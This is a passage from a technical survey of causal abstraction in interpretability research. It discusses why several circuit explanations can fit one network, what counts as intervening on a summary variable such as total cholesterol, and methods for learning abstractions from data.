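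The swaps ruled out 52 formulas, and the four that fit the second network are also variations on one method. One is "at least one input is on, and not both". Another is "not (both are on or neither is)", which uses the same two facts with some labels reversed. The remaining two check one of these facts twice.

The location was less certain, because either of two units in the first hidden layer could carry "at least one input is on". A simpler network shows how this can happen. Suppose units a and c are each 1 if at least one input is on, unit b is the number of inputs that are on, and the output is "true" if a + c > b. In the high-level model, E means "at least one is on", F means "both are on", and the answer is "E and not F". We pair F with b.

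Every swap of a single variable gives the predicted answer whether we pair E with a alone, with c alone, or with both. For example, with base (0,0) and source (1,0), swapping a alone gives 1 + 0 > 0, which is "true", as predicted. But if we swap E and F together, again from (1,0) into (0,0), the high-level model predicts "true", while swapping only a and b gives 1 + 0 > 1, which is "false". Of the 64 possible joint swaps, nine fail when E is paired with a alone and none fail when it is paired with both a and c.

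*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* also defines IIA by swapping one variable at a time, so swapping several at once might remove some of the alignments it counts.

### Larger networks and harder training

The researchers repeated the count as they increased each of the two hidden layers from two units to five. The median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of alignments rose from 8 to 3,700. These medians exclude networks for which the search found no explanation. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one alignment, and none had exactly one circuit reading. The circuit counts are underestimates because the search skipped circuits that used most of the network.

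Training a fixed-size network to compute several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, up to four gates. The researchers had expected this, since a network that computes more gates has fewer units to spare. Adding noise to the training inputs helped less. It cut the average number of circuits from 52 to 29 and hardly changed the number of alignments, but it raised the number of readings from 107,000 to 285,000.

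A language model has far more units than these networks but must also use them for many tasks, so the two trends lead to opposite predictions. As a step towards larger networks, the researchers trained one to tell handwritten zeros from ones and found 3,209 working circuits in its last few layers. But those layers were as small as the XOR network, so the result is weak evidence about larger networks.

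Pretrained models provide better evidence. In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) searched GPT-2 for circuits that solve indirect object identification, penalising each new circuit for overlapping with earlier ones. They found two circuits, with 1,158 and 1,289 connections, that share only 96 connections and each solve the task perfectly when everything else is switched off. Even in a circuit of three connections, no connection was indispensable, because the search could always find another good circuit without it.

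Chen and colleagues conclude that no single circuit is the mechanism for a task. Their results support this conclusion more strongly than they support the idea that GPT-2 contains two independent mechanisms. Removing the first circuit leaves 93% of the second in place, yet accuracy falls to about 46%, no better than guessing between the two names. The search may have built each circuit from parts that normally work together.

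Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, tested every subset of 12 selected neurons in three models with 1 to 1.7 billion parameters. When asked who killed the father of the main character of *The Lion King*, a model answers "Scar". It answers "Simba" if the neurons are given the values they have when it is asked who the main character is. Across all the questions, replacing the values of all 12 neurons changed the answer in 28 cases. In 17 of these, two subsets with no neurons in common could each change the answer on its own.

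Such alternatives existed in 13 of the 15 cases where the model only slightly preferred the right answer, but in only 4 of the 13 where it strongly preferred it. Yavuz chose the dividing line after seeing some of the results, so the pattern is tentative. But it makes sense, because many small changes can alter the answer when the model's preference is slight. A researcher who finds several locations may therefore have learned more about how easily the answer changes than about where the model stores a variable.

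### Two inputs that are always equal

The choice of inputs can also hide a difference between models. Suppose a system has two inputs, X1 and X2. X3 copies X1, X4 copies X2, and the output X5 copies X3. The output therefore depends only on X1. In the available data the two inputs are always equal, so the only cases are (0,0) and (1,1).

The high-level model is a chain in which Y2 copies Y1 and Y3 copies Y2. We correctly pair Y2 with X3 and Y3 with X5, but incorrectly pair Y1 with X2, so the model represents the wrong input as the cause.

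It still passes, because it gives the right value for every variable on both inputs. If the base is (0,0) and the source is (1,1), swapping X3 changes the output to 1, as the model predicts when Y2 is 1. The reverse swap works too. The full consistency equation holds for all of these interventions, so comparing intermediate variables as well as answers would not reveal the mistake.

Changing one input without the other does reveal it.

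| Inputs (X1, X2) | Actual output | Prediction if Y1 is X1 | Prediction if Y1 is X2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0,0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (1,1) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| (1,0) | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| (0,1) | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The corresponding interchange intervention runs the system on (1,1) and takes only X2 from (0,0). The output stays at 1, but the model based on X2 predicts 0.

One could defend the wrong model by restricting it to cases where the inputs are equal. Its predictions would then be correct, but it would still be wrong about which input the system uses. More data of the same kind would not help, because it would never include cases where the inputs differ. No finite set of tests can rule out every surprise, since a system could match the model on every tested input and differ on the next. Researchers therefore need some assumption about which untested cases matter.

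Khanzadeh, Platnick and colleagues (2026), in *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models*, turn the search for a separating intervention into a procedure.

1. Start with all the candidate models that fit the observations.
2. Find a permitted intervention on which two of them disagree. A cost limit determines how far an intervention may depart from what was observed.
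3. Run it on the real system and discard the candidates that predicted the wrong result.
4. Repeat until no permitted intervention separates the remaining candidates.

Several candidates may remain, but they all predict the same result for every permitted intervention. If the true model was among the original candidates, these predictions also match the real system.

Khanzadeh and colleagues tested this on networks that classify coloured handwritten digits whose ink hue tracks digit size. On these images, nobody can distinguish a network that responds to shape from one that responds to colour. The procedure needed 13.6 edits per image on average to certify what a network was responding to. The guarantee fails if the true model is not on the list of candidates. When a network bypassed a unit that every candidate relied on, 20 extra random interventions refuted 69% of the certificates that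 covered interventions on that unit. This is a serious limitation for language models, where the list is usually short and made by hand.

### When different explanations describe the same mechanism

Two circuits can also look different but do the same thing. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) studied a copying task in which a model reads "A B C D", some other words and then "A B C", and should continue with "D". They extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models, using words from four frequency bands and a mixture of all four. In the largest model, circuits from different bands shared on average only 37% of their combined connections. This low overlap does not by itself show that the model copies rare and common words in different ways.

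Bayat Makou and colleagues count circuits as equivalent if they work on each other's inputs, if the connections found in only one of them help similarly on all inputs, and if the model's activations can be swapped between kinds of input. By this standard, they found no reliable evidence of different mechanisms. Connections found for only one kind of input raised accuracy on the other kinds by 81–97% of the amount they raised it on their own kind. In every model except the smallest, the connections found for at least three of the five kinds gave nearly the full circuit's accuracy, and swapping activations between kinds gave an interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) of at least 0.94.

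To check that their tests could detect a real difference, they trained small transformers to copy from the prompt or recall a memorised answer, depending on the first token. In six transformers, removing parts of the network confirmed that the two methods relied on different components. The tests distinguished the methods in all six, and connections specific to one method did not help with the other.

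The swaps are weaker evidence than the score suggests. Bayat Makou and colleagues swapped the whole activation vector at the final position, and in most models the best layer was close to the end. By then, the vector may already contain the answer, however the model found it. The circuits were also not fully interchangeable. In the largest model, circuits from the two lower-frequency bands got 92% right on the higher-frequency words, but circuits from the higher-frequency bands got only 72% right on the lower-frequency words.

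Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion about GPT-2 Small on indirect object identification. Mahale varied seven choices an analyst must make, such as how to score a circuit and what to put in place of the activations it leaves out. Each of the 7,561 combinations that yielded a circuit also yielded a short statement about which layers matter most and how many components are involved. The statements differed in 73% of pairs of combinations. The most common statement named early layers, and the next most common named late ones. When Mahale compared only circuits of the same size and looked only at the layers, disagreement fell to 27%.

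Mahale argues that these circuits are not one mechanism described in different ways, because they do not succeed on the same examples. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond what the circuits' accuracy would produce by chance, was only 0.015. But a third of the circuits had ten connections, and at that size they were right about half the time, so they barely performed the task. Accurate circuits can also have a low kappa. If two circuits were each right 95% of the time and their errors were unrelated, they would agree on about 90% of examples but have a kappa of zero. The study is good evidence that an analyst's choices affect the stated explanation, but weaker evidence that the mechanisms differ.

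### Comparing explanations through the networks that fit them

*Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (Sun and Toneva, 2026) defines two explanations as equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. By this definition, the first two XOR formulas above are equivalent, because a unit that carries "both are on" also carries "not both".

The definition depends on which alignment maps are allowed. With unrestricted maps, all algorithms for the same task would count as equivalent.

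Nobody can list every network that implements an explanation, so Sun and Toneva approximate the comparison. Their method estimates whether two networks share an explanation without requiring anyone to specify the explanation.

1. Make a variant of the first network by changing parts outside its circuit, which should leave its algorithm intact.
2. Check whether the first network's activations are closer to the variant's than to the second network's. Activations are close if a linear map converts each set into the other with little error.
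3. Do the same starting from the second network.
4. Repeat this n times, and count the comparisons s in which a network is closer to its own variant.

The score, called congruity, is 1 − |s/n − 1|, where n is the number of rounds and s is the number of comparisons in which a network is closer to its own variant. Ten rounds contain 20 comparisons. If s is 10, the two networks are indistinguishable by this measure and the score is 1. If s is 15, the score is 0.5, and if s is 20, the score is 0.

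Sun and Toneva first tested the method on networks that check whether a list contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. They wrote six algorithms for this, four based on sorting and two on counting, and generated 100 networks for each. Congruity was high between networks with the same algorithm, but it averaged 0.43 between different sorting algorithms and 0.01 between sorting and counting, so congruity also reflected how similar the algorithms were.

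They then compared GPT-2 and Pythia models on indirect object identification. Earlier studies had found that the GPT-2 models share one circuit for this task and the Pythia models share a different one. Average congruity was 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families but 0.13 between them. This agrees with the earlier studies, but the families also differ in training data and architecture, which could make their activations differ even if they used the same algorithm.

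If the method is reliable, researchers could explain a small model and apply the result to a larger one. The method does not help much with the XOR networks, where the problem is to determine which of several explanations fits a single network. Researchers must also have already found the circuit to know which parts are safe to change.

### Does an explanation have to be unique?

One position is that if two explanations both predict what a network will do and both allow people to control it, there is no need to choose between them. Wu and colleagues partly relied on this view when they defended distributed alignment search against the charge of producing illusions. Similarly, the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian versions of classical mechanics describe a system in different terms but make the same predictions, and physicists use whichever is more convenient.

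The opposing position is that mechanistic interpretability is meant to explain how a network actually works, and that a test does not establish this if two conflicting accounts pass it. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* suggests stricter requirements for people who hold this view, such as a causal justification for every part an explanation leaves out, and agreement between several kinds of evidence. Some methods for learning variables come with proofs of uniqueness under certain assumptions, as in *Unsupervised Causal Abstractions Discovery*.

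Unlike the two versions of mechanics, which agree about every experiment, rival explanations of a network often agree only about the swaps that someone has run. In the example with equal inputs, the rivals seemed interchangeable until one input changed without the other. Requiring explanations to agree on all the interventions that matter for a given purpose is more useful than requiring a unique explanation.

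Steering a model's answers on familiar prompts is the least demanding goal. Any alignment that reliably produces the intended change without unwanted side effects is enough, even if other alignments would also work.

When several explanations pass the same test, we can predict the network's behaviour in a new situation only if they all give the same prediction for it. For example, a bank that wants to know whether a network judges applicants by income or by postcode needs an explanation that still holds when the two are no longer correlated.

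Removing a behaviour requires knowing every part of the network that can produce it. If two separate groups of neurons are each sufficient, a researcher who stops at the first explanation that works may disable only one group and leave the behaviour intact.

Audits require agreement between analysts. The EU's AI Act obliges providers of high-risk systems to document their general logic, and Mahale argues that such a document is of little use if a second competent analyst would have written an incompatible one. Mahale proposes accepting a statement only if a large majority of defensible analyses support it, and considers thresholds from 80% to 95%. For GPT-2 Small, 41% of the analyses supported the most common statement.

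Claims about how a network computes something, such as whether it compares objects in pairs or adds before converting to a month, come closest to needing a unique answer. Such a claim can still be justified if rival models differ in their labels or in which of several redundant connections they include, but not if they disagree about an intermediate step, even when they all give the right final answer.

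## What counts as an intervention on a summary variable

Comparing models by their predictions about interventions works only if people agree on what it means to set a high-level variable. This is often unclear because a high-level variable leaves out detail, so there are usually many low-level ways to set it to a given value, and they may have different effects.

### Total cholesterol

Spirtes and Scheines (2004) used cholesterol to illustrate the problem. Total cholesterol is roughly the sum of LDL, which raises the risk of heart disease, and HDL, which lowers it. Suppose for simplicity that a person's risk score is LDL minus HDL, and that we want to know what happens if we set the total to 200.

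| LDL | HDL | Total | Risk score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 50 | 200 | 100 |
| 100 | 100 | 200 | 0 |
| 50 | 150 | 200 | −100 |

Spirtes and Scheines call the manipulation ambiguous because the question has no single answer. *Well Defined Interventions and Causal Variable Choice* points out that the ambiguity remains even without confounding or random error, so a larger or cleaner trial would not remove it.

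According to Rubenstein and colleagues, experiments that changed patients' total cholesterol through diet caused confusion about its effect on heart disease. Some found that raising the total led to less heart disease, and others found that it led to more. Diets that raise LDL and diets that raise HDL both raise the total, but they have opposite effects on the heart.

Xia and Bareinboim (2025), in *Causal Abstraction Inference under Lossy Representations*, call the rule that total cholesterol breaks the abstract invariance condition. Two low-level states may share a high-level value only if they have the same high-level consequences. To state it exactly, let f_C(v, u) be the values that a group C of low-level variables takes when its causes have the values in v and the background conditions are u. The condition is that whenever τ(v₁) = τ(v₂),

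τ_C(f_C(v₁, u)) = τ_C(f_C(v₂, u))

for every group C and every u. With 150 and 50 as v₁ and 100 and 100 as v₂, τ gives a total of 200 for both, but the risk is 100 on the left and 0 on the right.

Whether the condition holds also depends on how finely the high-level model describes the outcome. If the model recorded only whether the risk exceeds 150, these two states would no longer conflict, but 190 and 10 would still conflict with both.

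The rule for B2 has to stay undefined for activations that no input produces. If it covered them, the hand-built equality network would break the condition too.

### Averaging over the low-level versions

Researchers usually assume the condition holds when they use an abstraction. Xia and Bareinboim point out that researchers can rarely check it, because the true low-level model is seldom known. Any method that compresses data will violate the condition if the lost information matters later.

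Their alternative, a projected abstraction, treats setting a high-level variable as a random choice among its low-level versions. If we set the variable to v, the probability of version c is

P(c | τ(c) = v, values of the variable's high-level causes).

Each version therefore gets the share it normally has among cases with the same value and the same causes. (If hidden factors affect both the variable and others in the model, the formula also conditions on those.)

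Their main example has two insurance companies with equal numbers of customers.

| Plan | Price | Share at company 1 | Share at company 2 | Claims approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | cheap | 40% | 10% | 90% |
| 2 | cheap | 10% | 40% | 10% |
| 3 | expensive | 50% | 50% | 90% |

A data scientist who records only the price wants to know how a cheap plan affects approval. At company 1, four-fifths of cheap plans are plan 1, so the answer is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74. The answer is 0.26 at company 2 and 0.50 across all customers.

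The high-level model keeps the price as a variable and treats the choice between the two cheap plans as random background. It also needs a direct arrow from company to approval. In the low-level model, the company affects approval only through the plan, but when we know only the price, we can use the company to infer which cheap plan the customer probably has. Without the arrow, the high-level model would imply that cheap plans do equally well at both companies. If the lost detail affects two later variables, the high-level model also has to treat them as sharing a hidden cause.

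Xia and Bareinboim proved that, given the full low-level model, one can always build a high-level model that agrees with it on every high-level question, including counterfactual ones such as whether a rejected claim would have succeeded under an expensive plan. But the agreement is partly true by definition, because they average the low-level answer over the versions too. They also say that other distributions are possible.

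The figure 0.74 is right for someone who gets a cheap plan the way company 1's customers usually do. It is wrong for either plan alone, and it would become wrong on average if the company stopped selling plan 1. Similarly, suppose half the people with a total cholesterol of 200 have the first combination in the table and half have the second. The model then gives an average risk of 50, which nobody actually has and which does not predict the effect of a diet that raises only LDL. A projected abstraction gives the question a definite meaning, but reconciling the diet experiments still requires measuring LDL and HDL separately.

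Two experiments with coloured handwritten digits test the method. In the first, the high-level model recorded only whether an image was light or dark, and the task was to estimate how shade affects a colour label for a given digit. When the model included the extra arrows, its error fell as the sample grew and was lower than that of a model trained on the full images. The model could not learn the right answer without the arrows, which is good evidence that they are necessary. The experiment provides little evidence about whether the distribution over versions is the right one, because the same distribution defines the correct answer.

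The second experiment generated images after changing the digit. Colour depended on the digit in the data, with red zeros and cyan fives. Setting the digit to 0 should produce zeros of every colour, while asking how images of fives would have looked as zeros should produce cyan zeros. An earlier method did this fairly well with a 16-dimensional summary of each image but failed with a one-bit summary. The new method produced suitable images even with one bit because it sampled the missing detail. Most of the detail in those images comes from the sampling, so the experiment does not show that one bit adequately describes an image.

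### Many activation patterns for one value

In a neural network, a huge number of activation patterns can correspond to one value of a high-level variable. An interchange intervention chooses one of these patterns by running the network on a source input. The choice of source inputs therefore determines a distribution over the patterns that excludes patterns no real input produces. However, combining a pattern with the base input's other activations can still create an unnatural state.

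The effect on the score can be large. Suppose we give the hand-built equality network whole numbers of any size instead of zeros and ones, so that "the second pair differs" covers both a gap of 1 and a gap of 300. If the base's first pair differs by 1, the high-level model predicts "yes" after a swap from either source, since both pairs then mismatch. The network outputs 0, which means "yes", when the source's gap is 1, but it outputs 299 − 0.99 × 301 = 1.01, which means "no", when the gap is 300.

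If a tenth of the sources with a mismatch have the large gap and the rest the small one, 90% of these swaps succeed. If half have the large gap, only 50% succeed, even though the network, high-level model and alignment are the same. A projected abstraction would summarise the first case as "yes with probability 0.9". That is accurate for those sources, but it makes the failures look random when they happen whenever the gap is large. Splitting the variable to record the size of the gap would be more informative, as measuring LDL and HDL separately is. In this example, the network also gets the task wrong on inputs with such unequal gaps, so ordinary testing could have revealed the problem.

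Xia and Bareinboim's formula can't be applied to networks unchanged, because it conditions on the variable's causes, and a network's input determines its hidden activations. If the second pair in the base input matches, every activation pattern for "differs" has probability zero given that input, so the formula is undefined. Interchange interventions avoid this by taking the pattern from another input, the source, but the pattern may also carry other information about the source. Choosing sources that resemble the base in everything except the variable would reduce this problem, though the resulting score would apply only when the source and base are that similar.

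### When a prediction cannot fail

So far we have assumed that we can tell whether someone has set a variable. *What is causal about causal models and representations?* (Jørgensen, Gresele and Weichwald, 2025) argues that deciding this carelessly makes a causal model impossible to refute.

In their example, Omar has measured two correlated quantities, A and B, and wants to know which causes the other. Sofia is sure that A causes B, so she predicts that A will keep its usual distribution if he sets B to 5. Omar does something that makes B equal to 5, but A is now always 1. Sofia replies that he must have intervened on A as well, and asks him to change only B. He tries again, and this time B is 5 and A has its usual distribution. Sofia takes this as proof that she was right.

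But Sofia would count an action as "setting B" only if it left A unchanged, so her prediction could not fail. She could have defended it the same way even if B caused A.

Jørgensen and colleagues use "interpretation" to mean a rule for deciding which real actions count as which interventions in a model. Sofia's interpretation is circular, because an action counts as a given intervention exactly when it produces the result the model predicts. Under this interpretation, every model that fits the observational data also passes every experiment, even if its arrows point the wrong way.

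The circle is hard to avoid, because four reasonable requirements lead straight to it:

- An action that produces exactly the result predicted for an intervention counts as that intervention.
- No action counts as two interventions with different predicted results.
- Whether an action counts as an intervention does not depend on which other interventions we include in the model.
- An action that creates dependencies ruled out by the model's graph does not count as an intervention.

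Suppose an action changes something and counts as intervention d. Its result must fit the graph, so some intervention b predicts that result exactly, even if b has to change the rule for every variable. If we add b to the model's list of interventions, the action counts as b, because it behaves like b. It also still counts as d, because adding b to the list doesn't affect whether it does. But an action cannot count as two interventions with different predictions, so d must predict the same result as b. The action can therefore count as d only if its result is the one d predicts.

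Jørgensen and colleagues apply this to a version of the cholesterol example in which LDL and HDL vary independently and the average heart disease score is 2 × LDL − HDL. A model with an arrow from total cholesterol to heart disease, fitted to data collected without interventions, predicts that raising average total cholesterol by 1 raises the average score by 0.5.

| Action | Change in total | Actual change in score | Predicted change in score |
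|---|---|---|---|
| Raise LDL by 1 | 1 | 2 | 0.5 |
| Raise HDL by 1 | 1 | −1 | 0.5 |
| Raise each by 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Under the circular interpretation, only the last action counts as an intervention on total cholesterol alone. The other two count as interventions on both total cholesterol and heart disease, so they do not falsify the model.

Refutation is possible only if we give up at least one of the four requirements. One option is to count any action that gives the variable the intended distribution as an intervention, whatever else it changes. Raising LDL then refutes the model. A model in which heart disease causes total cholesterol also fails, so these two variables have no valid causal model under that interpretation.

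Another option is to count only the simplest action that sets the variable, but then the result depends on what "simplest" means. For example, people might normally choose at random among six positions, three to the left of a starting point and three to the right. The middle position on each side is closest to the start, and the three on the left have rewards of +1, −1 and +1, in that order. A model that records only "left" or "right" predicts a reward of +1 for two-thirds of the people sent left. This is correct if the simplest way to go left is the least specific one, choosing among the three positions at random. It is wrong if the simplest way is the shortest walk, because everyone sent left then goes to the middle position and gets −1.

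Xia and Bareinboim's formula also gives a random choice among the three here, so we can see their distribution as a convention about which actions count as going left.

### Stating the edit in advance

A researcher can specify an intervention on a neural network as an edit that sets particular coordinates, at a particular layer and token position, to chosen values before the network finishes running. Anyone can check that the edit was made without looking at the output, so nobody can give Sofia's reply about the edit itself.

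Jørgensen and colleagues argue that causal abstraction usually leads to an infinite regress. To decide whether an action counts as a high-level intervention, we ask whether it counts as a corresponding low-level one, and answering that seems to require a model at a still lower level. They accept that neural networks are an exception. The regress stops at the neurons because engineers build the network as a causal model and its architecture supplies the graph. They think most applications have no such level.

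However, this only settles what counts as an intervention on neurons. Saying that an edit sets the carry to 1 also requires an alignment. Distributed alignment search (DAS) learns its alignment, a rotation, from whether swaps have the predicted effects. During training, an edit counts as setting the carry because it has the effects the high-level model predicts, which is Sofia's criterion. The theorem about unrestricted alignment maps describes the extreme case, in which every high-level model that solves the task passes under some alignment map.

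Fixing the rotation and then testing it on new pairs avoids this circularity, because the prediction can then fail, as it did for most of Dalton's carry swaps. But the failure counts against the high-level model and the alignment together, and Jørgensen and colleagues make the same point about failed predictions in general. A researcher can always reply that the carry is in another layer or needs a more flexible map. To test the high-level model itself, researchers would have to state in advance which locations and maps they will search and what score would count as failure.

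Swapping activations to change a model's answer about a person's field of study should not change its answer about their birth year, and the RAVEL benchmark scores these two effects separately. Researchers can treat an unchanged birth year as a prediction to test, or they can require it before they count a swap as setting the field of study. If they require it, they cannot also report it as a finding.

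Even a valid formal abstraction can leave open which low-level actions count as interventions on a high-level variable. In another example from Jørgensen and colleagues, the low-level variable is a random number from 1 to 4, and the high-level model describes it as two independent binary digits. This meets one of Beckers and Halpern's definitions of abstraction. The high-level model predicts that setting the second digit to 0 leaves the first digit equally likely to be 0 or 1. But the only available actions set the whole number, which fixes both digits. If setting the number to 1 counts as setting the second digit to 0, the prediction fails, but if it counts only as setting both digits, the model's predictions hold.

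For broader traits of a language model, there may be no agreed edit that counts as an intervention. Jørgensen and colleagues give the example of making a model more honest. Developers could train it on human feedback, use constitutional AI (training guided by written principles) or choose some other procedure. There is no shared understanding of whether these are the same intervention, or of which other traits have to stay the same.

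### A common language for the definitions

Two recent papers restate the competing definitions of abstraction in category theory, a branch of mathematics that studies processes and how they combine. The central requirement in both is a general form of the consistency equation, in which translating before running a process must give the same answer as translating afterward. Mathematicians call a family of translations with this property a natural transformation.

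Englberger and Dhami (2025), in *Causal Abstractions, Categorically Unified*, apply the requirement to each mechanism in a model. They also distinguish two reasons for merging values. Suppose A affects B, B affects C, and we merge some values of B. The chain remains a correct description if the merged values all have the same effect on C, which is the idea behind the abstract invariance condition. It also remains correct if A affects only which merged group B falls into, not the mix of values within it.

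The insurance example fails both tests because the two cheap plans have different approval rates and the two companies sell them in different proportions. If both companies sold the same mix, the extra arrow would be unnecessary, even though the plans' approval rates would still differ. Similarly, total cholesterol would be an adequate summary for comparing diets that don't change the mix of LDL and HDL at each total.

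Englberger and Dhami also consider three concepts stored as three directions in a two-dimensional space, as can happen when a network represents more concepts than it has dimensions. Fixing the values along two of the directions determines the value along the third, so nobody can set all three independently. They describe sparse autoencoders as an attempt to find a translation into a model where the concepts can be set independently.

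*Causal and Compositional Abstraction* applies the requirement to queries, the questions one can ask about a model, and separates two kinds of abstraction. In the first kind, a query leaves the value open, as in "what happens to the output when we set Z?", and each high-level query can be mapped to one low-level query. In the second, a query specifies a value, as in "set total cholesterol to 200". Many low-level interventions may correspond to that query, so the map has to go from the low level to the high level. Constructive abstraction is an example of the first kind and exact transformation of the second, although many definitions have a version of each. The framework also covers interchange interventions and distributed abstraction.

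The paper also defines a stricter notion, in which every high-level mechanism has to match some part of the low-level model. Englberger and Dhami's definition, after a correction, is a special case of this notion. They had left open whether exact transformations fit their framework, and the query-based account includes them. It is still unknown how often the stricter notion applies to typical abstractions. Englberger and Dhami leave models with feedback loops to future work.

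A common language makes the definitions easier to compare, but it does not determine which one suits which purpose, and *Causal and Compositional Abstraction* notes that researchers have not agreed on this. The central equation also assumes that high-level and low-level queries have already been paired. We can use it to check whether a proposed pairing is consistent, but not to decide whether a diet that raises only LDL should count as setting total cholesterol.

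## Learning abstractions when the underlying system is unknown

Even if nutritionists agreed on which diets count as setting total cholesterol, they would not know every step by which food affects the heart, and they could rarely assign people's diets for years at a time. They mostly have observational data, or records of what people ate and what happened to them. By contrast, someone who studies a neural network has the whole low-level model and can rerun it on the same input with any activation changed. Several methods try to learn an abstraction without that access, or without a high-level model that a person has proposed.

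### Three levels of causal questions

The computer scientist Judea Pearl sorts causal questions into three levels: association (what seeing one thing tells us about another), intervention (what would happen if we changed something), and counterfactuals (what would have happened in a particular case if something had been different).

Xia and Bareinboim (2024), in *Neural Causal Abstractions*, illustrate the first two levels with an invented cancer drug that patients take in two doses. Half of the patients are wealthy. Taking both doses raises a wealthy patient's chance of recovery from 10% to 90%, because wealthy patients have better nutrition and medical care, and does nothing for the others. Wealthy patients are also much more likely to take both doses. If X = 1 means taking both doses and Y = 1 means recovering, then

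P(Y = 1 | X = 1) = 0.85, but P(Y = 1 | do(X = 1)) = 0.50.

The first number is the recovery rate among people who happened to take both doses. The "do" in the second means that an intervention gives everyone both doses. The numbers differ because 94% of the people who chose both doses were wealthy, compared with half of all patients. Wealth is a confounder, a common cause of the treatment and the outcome that makes them correlate for reasons other than the treatment's effect.

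Even a perfect trial can leave a counterfactual question unanswered. Suppose half of the patients recover with a drug and half recover without it. The drug might do nothing, or it might cure everyone who would have stayed ill and prevent the recovery of everyone else. The trial results would be the same in both cases, but a treated patient who recovered would have recovered without the drug only in the first.

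Bareinboim and others proved that, without further assumptions, data from one level of the causal hierarchy (observations, interventions, counterfactuals) almost never settle questions about the next. Xia and Bareinboim later proved a version for abstractions, showing that a high-level model that perfectly matches the observational data will almost never also match the real system's behavior under interventions.

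A researcher can answer questions at all three levels about a neural network by running it. An interchange intervention is a counterfactual test because it keeps the base input and shows what the output would have been if some activations had come from the source input.

### Two correlated features in one network

Suppose a network decides loan applications from an applicant's income (high or low) and postcode (A or B). Of 1,000 applicants, 450 have a high income and postcode A, 450 have a low income and postcode B, and the other two combinations have 50 each. One hidden unit copies the income, another copies the postcode, and the output copies the income unit.

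| | Income | Postcode |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of a probe on the hidden layer | 100% | 100% |
| Approval rate among applicants with high income / postcode A | 100% | 90% |
| Approval rate among applicants with low income / postcode B | 0% | 10% |
| Approval rate after setting the unit to "high" / "A" | 100% | 50% |
| Approval rate after setting the unit to "low" / "B" | 0% | 50% |

Setting the postcode unit has no effect, so the network does not use the postcode, even though the probe finds both features and the approval rates make the postcode look important.

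Someone without access to the network could reach the same conclusion from records that include both features. Among high-income applicants, the approval rate is 100% in both postcodes. Comparing applicants with the same income, which statisticians call adjusting for income, works here because the records include the one common cause that matters. It would fail if the records left out income or if the two features were perfectly correlated.

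Intervening on the network shows which unit matters, but confounding can still mislead us about what that unit represents. Suppose a researcher proposes that the decision depends only on the postcode and pairs "postcode" with the income unit. After each swap, the high-level model predicts the decision that fits the source's postcode, while the network gives the decision that fits the source's income. These decisions agree for 900 of the 1,000 possible sources, so the wrong model gets an interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) of 90%, against a chance level of 50%. If we draw sources only from the 100 applicants whose postcode and income fit different decisions, the IIA falls to 0%.

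### When data can answer a high-level question

Leaving out detail can create confounding that the full records would have let us remove. In the drug example, a team might merge the two doses into one variable, "full treatment", and drop wealth as irrelevant. Their data then show that 34% of people had the full treatment and that 85% of those recovered, which is 29% of everyone. The data don't show how the other 66% would have done with the treatment. Treating everyone would give a recovery rate of 95% if all of them would have recovered and 29% if none would have. Xia and Bareinboim give a causal model for each case, and both models match the data exactly.

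If the team keeps wealth in the model, they can calculate the right answer by adjusting for it:

P(Y = 1 | do(X = 1)) = Σ_r P(Y = 1 | X = 1, R = r) · P(R = r) = 0.1 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.5,

where R is 1 for wealthy patients and 0 for the others.

*Neural Causal Abstractions* gives a general method for finding out which situation one is in. It needs four things besides the data:

- A grouping of low-level variables. In a study of diet and weight, for example, carbohydrates, fat and protein might together become "calories".
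- A grouping of values. With calories equal to 4 × carbohydrates + 9 × fat + 4 × protein, in grams, a dish with 9 grams of carbohydrates and a dish with 4 grams of fat both count as 36.
- A causal diagram over the groups, which states which groups may affect which others and which may share an unrecorded cause.
- The abstract invariance condition, which total cholesterol breaks. The grouping by calories breaks it too if the body turns fat and carbohydrates into weight differently.

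Under these assumptions, Xia and Bareinboim prove that the data determine the answer to a low-level causal question if and only if the translated data determine the answer to the translated question. Scientists can therefore apply the usual rules of causal inference to a small diagram, which for a set of photographs might have three variables instead of thousands of pixels.

To apply the theorem, the researchers train two high-level models whose rules are neural networks. Both must reproduce the data, but one maximizes the answer to the causal question and the other minimizes it. If the two answers agree, they are correct. If they differ, as 95% and 29% do in the drug example, the data are not enough to determine the answer. This guarantee assumes that training finds the largest and smallest possible answers.

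Xia and Bareinboim tested the procedure on a simulated study of how restaurant dishes affect weight. The restaurant and the dish each had 32 possible values, while the high-level model recorded only whether the dish was unhealthy, whether it was high in calories and whether the customer was overweight. The largest and smallest answers quickly converged in the high-level model but stayed apart in models of the detailed data, although those data also determine the answer. So a good abstraction can make an effect much easier to estimate. The experiment provides no evidence about how to find one, because the researchers supplied the groups.

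Finding the groups of values from data is much harder. Xia and Bareinboim proved that, without further knowledge of the system, the only grouping guaranteed to satisfy the invariance condition is the one that keeps every value separate. For images, they therefore learned a code that can be used to reconstruct the original image. They later relaxed the condition with projected abstractions.

### Explaining one outcome of a simulation

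Scientists can often intervene on a simulated climate or brain as freely as on a neural network, but they often have no high-level model to test. *Targeted Reduction of Causal Models* (Kekić, Schölkopf and Besserve, 2023) presents a method for learning a few high-level causes of a single outcome Y that the scientist cares about.

Shift interventions add an amount to a variable and leave its usual causes in place. If we shift many variables at once, the effects add up. If we override them instead, an override late in the causal chain hides the effect of an earlier one.

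The method learns two linear maps, τ and ω. τ computes a high-level cause Z from the low-level variables, and ω converts low-level shifts into a shift of Z. Training minimises the average difference between the distribution over Z and Y that the simulation produces after a shift and the one that the high-level model predicts. If the difference is zero, the high-level model is an exact transformation for almost all of the interventions.

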